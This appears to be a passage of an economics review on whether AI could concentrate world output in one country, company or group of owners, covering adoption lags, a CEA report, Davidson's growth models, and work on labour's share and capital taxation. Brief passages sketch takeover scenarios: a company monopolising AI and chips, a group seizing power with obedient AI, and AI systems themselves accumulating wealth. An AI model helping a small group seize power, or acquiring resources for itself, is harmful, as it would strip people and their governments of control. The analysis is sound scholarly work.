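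Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026) reports the World Bank's finding that formal businesses in Nigeria already adopt AI at rates comparable to American ones. That is hard to reconcile with a ten-year lag in access. But most Nigerians work outside formal businesses, and a firm counts as an adopter whether it uses a chatbot to write letters or has automated its accounts. Infobae notes that people in the global South use AI more for learning, and those in the global North more for finding information and recommendations. Neither finding measures how much production AI has taken over.

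The adoption lag probably varies across the economy. The data on use suggest three or four years for software, while the wage formula gives 15 years for a robot in Lilongwe if costs halve every three years. Physical work makes up most of the output of very poor countries, so the longer lag would matter more to them. A better test would follow spending on AI and robots in the same industry across countries and check whether output per worker rises by similar amounts.

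### The Council of Economic Advisers' report

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026 by President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, raises the possibility that AI will cause a second Great Divergence, with the United States in front. The report has an openly political purpose, and its last main section promotes the administration's tax cuts, deregulation and energy policy as ways to secure "American AI dominance".

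The United States leads in AI investment. Its private investment in 2024 was $109 billion, compared with $9 billion in second-placed China, although the Council also cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025. The Council puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 74 percent, based on a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the total. The American lead in model quality is much smaller. Seven countries have a model among the top 200, and the best model from Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, is 11 months behind the American frontier.

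Ding's theory gives more weight to how widely a technology is used. The United States ranked only 21st on this measure in Microsoft's data for early 2026, with 31.3 percent of working-age people using AI. By the second quarter, the figure was 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 percent in Singapore. Technology may spread faster in small, rich countries, and Microsoft's figures don't measure how much people produce with AI.

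Some of the Council's inferences are poor. It treats AI investment's contribution to GDP in early 2025 as evidence against the lowest forecasts of AI's effect, but spending on data centres doesn't show that AI makes anyone more productive. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by 2.5 percent a year after ChatGPT's release, while the G7 countries averaged 1.1 percent. The Council calls this unsurprising, but nearly all of the members' growth came before the partnership existed.

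The forecasts in the report don't establish that a second Great Divergence is likely. For AI that can do only some human tasks, the forecast gains in GDP range from 1 to 45 percent, and most cover about ten years. If the United States gained 45 percent and everyone else gained nothing, its relative income would grow by a factor of 1.45 in a decade. That would be several times the historical pace of divergence, but it assumes both the highest forecast and no spread of AI to other countries. With Goldman Sachs's forecast of 7 percent, the gap would widen by less than a tenth even if AI didn't spread.

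One study in the Council's table, by Cristian Alonso and colleagues, models how AI could widen the income gap between rich and poor countries. It estimates a long-run American gain of between 4.7 and 19.5 percent. The high figure and the widening gap both come from the case in which AI mainly replaces unskilled workers, whose low wages are poor countries' main advantage.

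## Whether one country, company or group of owners could come to hold most of the world's output

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could raise its share above 99 percent simply by growing faster than everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let its holder dominate the world completely. Military force is the obvious way to gain such a lead, but Davidson thinks a country might also gain one through economic growth, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

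Ownership could also become concentrated without any country pulling ahead. If machines do all the work, the income goes to their owners, wherever the machines are.

### How a lead compounds

When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson expects this to end if AI can do all cognitive and physical work, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers, and larger economies would grow faster. He uses a version of the equation that reaches infinity at a finite date:

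Y = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40 and don't trade with each other. If k is 0.0005, they grow at 3 and 2 percent a year at first.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
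|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| 17 | 120 | 60 | 67 percent |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86 percent |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98 percent |

By year 30, the leader has grown tenfold and the follower only 2.5-fold, which gives the leader an 86 percent share. With weaker feedback, such as Roodman's estimate from world history, the leader's share after growing tenfold would be 76 percent.

The follower takes the same path as the leader, about 17 years later. The leader's eventual share therefore depends on the length of the lag and how fast output eventually doubles, and the leader can pull far ahead even if output never becomes infinite. In Davidson's example, the leader starts 50 percent larger, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If output eventually doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much as the follower,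 or about 99 percent of their combined output. If output doubles only every ten years, the leader ends up with 73 percent.

Doubling every two years means growth of about 41 percent a year. Davidson thinks advanced technology might eventually allow doubling within weeks, but notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. The models in earlier sections allow growth this fast only if AI can do research and nearly all physical work, and if either machines are cheap or people save most of what they earn.

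### Trade and the need for half of world output

Countries that trade with each other grow as one larger economy. If the United States, with 25 percent of world output, stopped trading while everyone else continued, the other countries would grow faster than it would. By the time their output had grown tenfold, American output would have grown only 1.4-fold, and the American share would be below 5 percent.

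A country or alliance needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Once it has that much, it can stop trading without losing its lead, and can threaten to do so to get terms that preserve that lead. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

Davidson thinks a single country could also come to hold most of the world's output. He says Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70 percent. He multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since multiplying the 25 percent share itself by eight would give 200 percent. The American ratio goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which is 73 percent of the total. China's goes from 1:4 to 8:4, or two thirds.

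The arithmetic is valid, but Britain is a weak precedent for the United States. When a country produces 1 percent of world output, multiplying its share gives nearly the same result as multiplying the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's. Britain gained about 8 percentage points of world output, while the United States would have to gain 48 to multiply its ratio by as much. Britain could also sell its cloth and iron to a world economy many times its size, but the rest of the world's economy is only three times as large as that of the United States.

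The eightfold figure also depends on the starting date. Angus Maddison's estimates put Britain's share at about 1.1 percent in 1500, 2.9 percent in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9 percent in 1870. The table applies the rise in Britain's ratio over each period to the United States.

| Period | Rise in the ratio of British output to the rest of the world's | American share after the same rise |
|---|---|---|
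| 1500–1870 | 8.9-fold | 75 percent |
| 1700–1870 | 3.3-fold | 52 percent |
| 1820–1870 | 1.8-fold | 38 percent |

Most of the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output came before 1820, when steam had barely begun to affect British growth, and some of it came from population growth. A rise like Britain's in the 170 years after 1700 would take the United States to a share of just over half. The United States could get there in about fifteen years if it grew at 10 percent a year while the rest of the world grew at 2 percent. No historical precedent supports that, so the case for it depends on growth models and on AI spreading slowly to other countries.

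### Self-sufficiency

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on printing machines from the Dutch company ASML, which the United States would have to reinvent if it stopped trading. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could accept the loss. If an end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of world output. An economy that doubled every year would then recover in 19 months, compared with 37 years at today's 3 percent growth. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

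This reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the other countries, which have ASML, lose one third of theirs. The leader then has only 43 percent of the remaining output and can no longer outgrow the other countries.

### Copying

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that rivals can copy technologies the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they caught up with richer countries. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to build, because it included a graph of how the model's performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also learn from taking apart any chip or robot they manage to buy.

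Copying raises a follower's share of output by shortening its lag behind the leader. When output doubles every two years, a follower 14 years behind ends up with less than 1 percent of combined output. A follower two years behind has 33 percent, and one six months behind has 46 percent. Whether followers can copy fast enough to keep up with faster discovery depends largely on whether they have capable AI of their own. Engineers working at human speed might take a year to understand a machine that the leader had replaced after a month.

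To stop other countries from copying its technology, the leading country's government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. Each sale helps the buyer's country learn to make the technology, which shrinks the leading country's advantage, but the seller doesn't bear that loss. Davidson doubts that the United States would block these sales by default, since doing so would make the country poorer for a time and exclude friendly democracies.

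Even if the United States led in AI, much of the new technology would probably be built abroad. The lead would give the country plenty of cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are elsewhere. American AI companies could earn a lot by instructing workers in German factories, for example, and robots built there would then build the next generation of robots there too.

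Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power in a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

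The argument excludes military intervention by design, which may be its largest gap. A nuclear-armed country that expected to end up with 1 percent of world output would have strong reasons to act while it was still powerful.

### The danger of setting a precedent

Countries might also refuse to join a breakaway alliance for fear that a smaller alliance would later exclude them. Suppose 100 people each control 1 percent of output. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

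Davidson suggests several reasons why this fear might not stop them. Members might accept the risk, share an ideology, or use AI to make promises they cannot break. A national government could also prevent half of its own economy from splitting off. He finds shared ideology and government power the most convincing. But government power helps only a single country, and no country has half of world output yet. The American-led alliance does, but it would need to rely on shared ideology or binding promises.

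### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If people could collect all of the sun's energy, and raw materials didn't run short, output could rise a billionfold. That is 30 doublings, which would take about 700 years at 3 percent annual growth and 30 years if output doubled every year.

A country with 60 percent of world output might claim only 60 percent of these resources, leaving its share unchanged. To increase its share, it would need an advantage from arriving first. Davidson leaves open whether such an advantage exists and gives no doubling time for expansion in space. Suppose the leader starts building in space five years before anyone else, and everyone then expands at the same pace. To hold 90 percent of the capacity when all the sunlight is in use, the leader would have to double its capacity at least every 19 months.

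Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Once technology stops improving, followers can normally catch up by copying. But if a country claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy while it had 90 percent of world output, the others would have too little energy left to catch up. Claiming that much energy would require industry in space that can build more of itself, which doesn't exist yet, and rival governments that let the leader take the resources. Those governments would have strong reasons to refuse, although Davidson suggests the leader might win their consent by promising to respect their sovereignty.

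### A single company

To hold most of the world's output, a company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before its competitors do and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, but it would also need factories, robots and power stations. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of physical capital.

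Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, which is more than a year of American spending on data centres, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. He expects physical capital to double about once a year after AI can do all human work. At that pace the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world built nothing.

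In a later note, Davidson says a company takeover is more plausible than he first thought, because AI might already have improved far beyond human level when the nine months begin. A company is also better coordinated than a country, and could more easily refuse sales that helped its rivals. But the government would have obvious security reasons to intervene, and he still thinks a takeover is unlikely. This route needs much faster growth in physical capital than the other routes to dominance in his essay, and nobody has shown that factories and robots could multiply that quickly.

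### Who receives the income when machines do the work

If American shareholders own robots in Germany, the robots add to German output and the German government can tax them, but the profits go to the shareholders. A small group of owners could therefore receive most of the world's income even if production stayed spread across many countries. This would require machines that can do all essential work and keep increasing in number, but growth wouldn't have to accelerate.

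Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models such an economy. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy or food. Other work, perhaps the arts or hospitality, is valuable but not essential for growth. Restrepo shows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, after which (in the case where all work is a bottleneck)

output = A × (Q + H)

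where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to do everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Total wages are A × H, because a worker is worth the computing power that employing them saves. Labour's share is H / (Q + H).

Suppose income from machines and income from labour both start at 100. If machine income doubles every two years and wages stay the same, labour's share of total income falls from 50 to 3 percent in ten years. The share falls only because machine income has grown to 3,200.

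The world is far from that point. By Restrepo's figures, all computers together can perform about 10^21 calculations a second, and one human brain can perform between 10^15 and 10^18. Eight billion brains therefore have at least 8,000 times the capacity of the computers. If computing power doubled every seven months, as AI computing power has recently, computers would catch up in about eight years on the lowest estimate of the brain's capacity and thirteen on the highest. That pace depends on rising spending, which can't continue forever, and more computing power can't do all human work without better AI and robots.

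Restrepo also argues that total wages wouldn't fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so employers would have to pay them at least as much to work elsewhere. But this holds only if workers can still afford the land and other inputs they need. A farmer who grows $100 of food on land that rents for $20 could no longer make a living the old way if data centres pushed the rent up to $150. Restrepo thinks AI would limit this problem by increasing the supply of energy and usable land. Even if total wages rose, some people's pay could drop suddenly when AI took over their last remaining task.

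### Why wealth might keep concentrating

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect those who are richest when full automation arrives, or their heirs, to end up owning nearly everything. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because each extra machine was worth less without more workers to use it, so when rich people accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. If robots could do the workers' jobs, returns would no longer fall this way.

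Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital became equally productive, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

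Trammell and Patel expect an even more unequal outcome, because much of ordinary families' wealth is in their homes, which don't help to build robots. The most productive capital would belong to companies. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 percent. Ownership of new private companies is even more concentrated, and the share of American corporate capital held by private firms rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

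Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two equally rich families earn 20 percent a year on their wealth, and one saves 90 percent of its income while the other saves half. After thirty years, the first family would be 8.2 times as rich as the second. With returns of 5 percent, it would be only 1.8 times as rich.

For one group of owners to hold most of the world's output, differences in saving or returns would have to last for generations. If everyone saved the same fraction, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses, inequality would stop rising, though Trammell and Patel suggest it could settle at a Gini coefficient of around 0.95. Rich people save more today, but most grew up in an economy where wages mattered, so the pattern may not persist.

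Jones puts more weight on how many essential tasks people keep. The table compares his views with those of Restrepo and of Trammell and Patel.

| | Restrepo | Trammell and Patel | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Falls to zero only if machines do every task |
| Wages | Total no lower than before AI, with losses for some | Could be very high, though a tiny share of income | Can rise in jobs that keep some human tasks |
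| What else is scarce | Possibly land and energy | Natural resources, at about 5 percent of income | Tasks that people still do |
| How to share the gains | Universal income, or shared returns from computing power | Progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide | More redistribution from much higher output |

### Whether labour's share would fall to zero

Past data offer limited support for such a fall. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports official figures in which labour's share of American income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. But *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites work by the economist Matthew Rognlie, who attributed much of the measured rise in capital's share to housing and companies' price markups, neither of which involves machines replacing workers. In an interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas also mentioned research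 that found no fall in labour's share when the accounting methods stay the same.

Capital's future share of income depends heavily on whether machines take over the last few tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, that share rises to 100 percent if machines take over every task. If people permanently keep some essential tasks, Baumol's cost disease pushes it down to zero.

People might also keep paying for things because a person made them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift towards goods and services whose human origin is part of their value. In an experiment Imas described to Patel, participants offered much more for a unique art print when they believed a person had made it. The premium shrank when the print was one of 500 copies.

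Trammell tests this idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods each person has and L the quantity of human services, and suppose that satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but people eventually have enough of them. If labour (L) stays at 1, its share of consumer spending rises from 9 percent when capital (K) is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

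Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, partly because machines will keep producing new kinds of goods. He told Patel that a Mongolian economist centuries ago might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses and yogurt and would spend everything else on singers. Some goods, such as weapons and legal services, also stay valuable because people use them to compete with one another. Human services also take up customers' time, which they may prefer to spend on better machine-made entertainment. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6 percent of American GDP, so this sector would have to grow enormously to support everyone else.

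Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share can rise a long way without reaching 100 percent. If people can still do some useful work, capital has to keep accumulating forever to make wages negligible. For that to happen, each new machine must always earn more than its loss in value plus the return savers require. Rapid progress makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers require 3 percent, machines have to earn more than 33 percent a year. Otherwise, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

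That condition is demanding but not impossible. Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital produces half its value each year, which would be well above Albrecht's 33 percent unless land or energy became scarce. Inequality would also be extreme well before labour's share reached zero. If capital received 80 percent of income, and the wealthiest people also had the highest wages, the American Gini coefficient for income would be about 0.68 (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.4, where 0.4 is an assumed figure for wages), which is above the South African record.

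### Taxing and sharing the gains

Workers can gain even when their share of income falls, if output grows fast enough. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) compares an economy with AI to one that grows by 2 percent a year and in which labour receives 60 percent of income. The table extends the calculation to thirty years and shows the labour share at which workers' total earnings are the same in both economies.

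| Growth with AI | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a year | 45 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 percent a year | 28 percent | 6 percent |

If wages disappeared completely, replacing them would take these percentages of output. In one of Marginal Revolution's scenarios, labour's share falls to 22.9 percent within ten years while output grows by 10 percent a year. Workers would then need transfers worth 5.3 percent of GDP. Jones similarly argues that a world transformed by AI would have far more output to redistribute. Making up for lost wages would be hardest if AI replaced many workers but barely raised growth.

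In one case in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption but lowers it for low-skilled households with little wealth, who lose wages and own few machines. Preventing automation to protect these households would shrink the economy. In another case in the same paper, a tax that eliminates automation lowers total consumption by 15 percent and the capital stock by 39 percent.

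Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, but admit that capital would move abroad more easily once robots could run factories anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax rate, and the investor then puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 percent, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At a return of 100 percent, it takes a year or less. A tax haven might even outgrow the countries trying to punish it, by the process described in Davidson's essay.

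International coordination would keep capital from escaping the tax by moving abroad, but people could still save less. Albrecht argues that workers would then pay much of the tax. If savers insist on 4 percent after tax, a 20 percent tax means capital must earn 5 percent before tax. Firms then use fewer machines, so workers produce and earn less. This is a strong objection while wages still matter. In a fully automated economy there are few wages to lose, but the tax would still slow growth. If machines produced output worth half their value each year and lost 10 percent of their value to wear, a fall in saving from 40 to 30 percent of output would cut annual growth from 10 to 5 percent.

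Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Land can't move abroad, but Trammell and Patel note that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the small share of income those resources earn. A flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, but it wouldn't stop wealth from concentrating. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) concludes that lasting reductions in inequality would require sharing the income from machines. Governments could do this by giving everyone a stake in capital or by taxing capital to pay for a universal income.

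All of this assumes that people still own the machines. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi objects that AI systems that could own and invest property would probably earn the best returns, and people's share of wealth would shrink along with their wages. He also expects a democracy facing such extreme inequality to redistribute a great deal. The outcome Trammell and Patel describe would require legal systems to protect enormous fortunes for generations, and voters to be unwilling or no longer able to tax them heavily.
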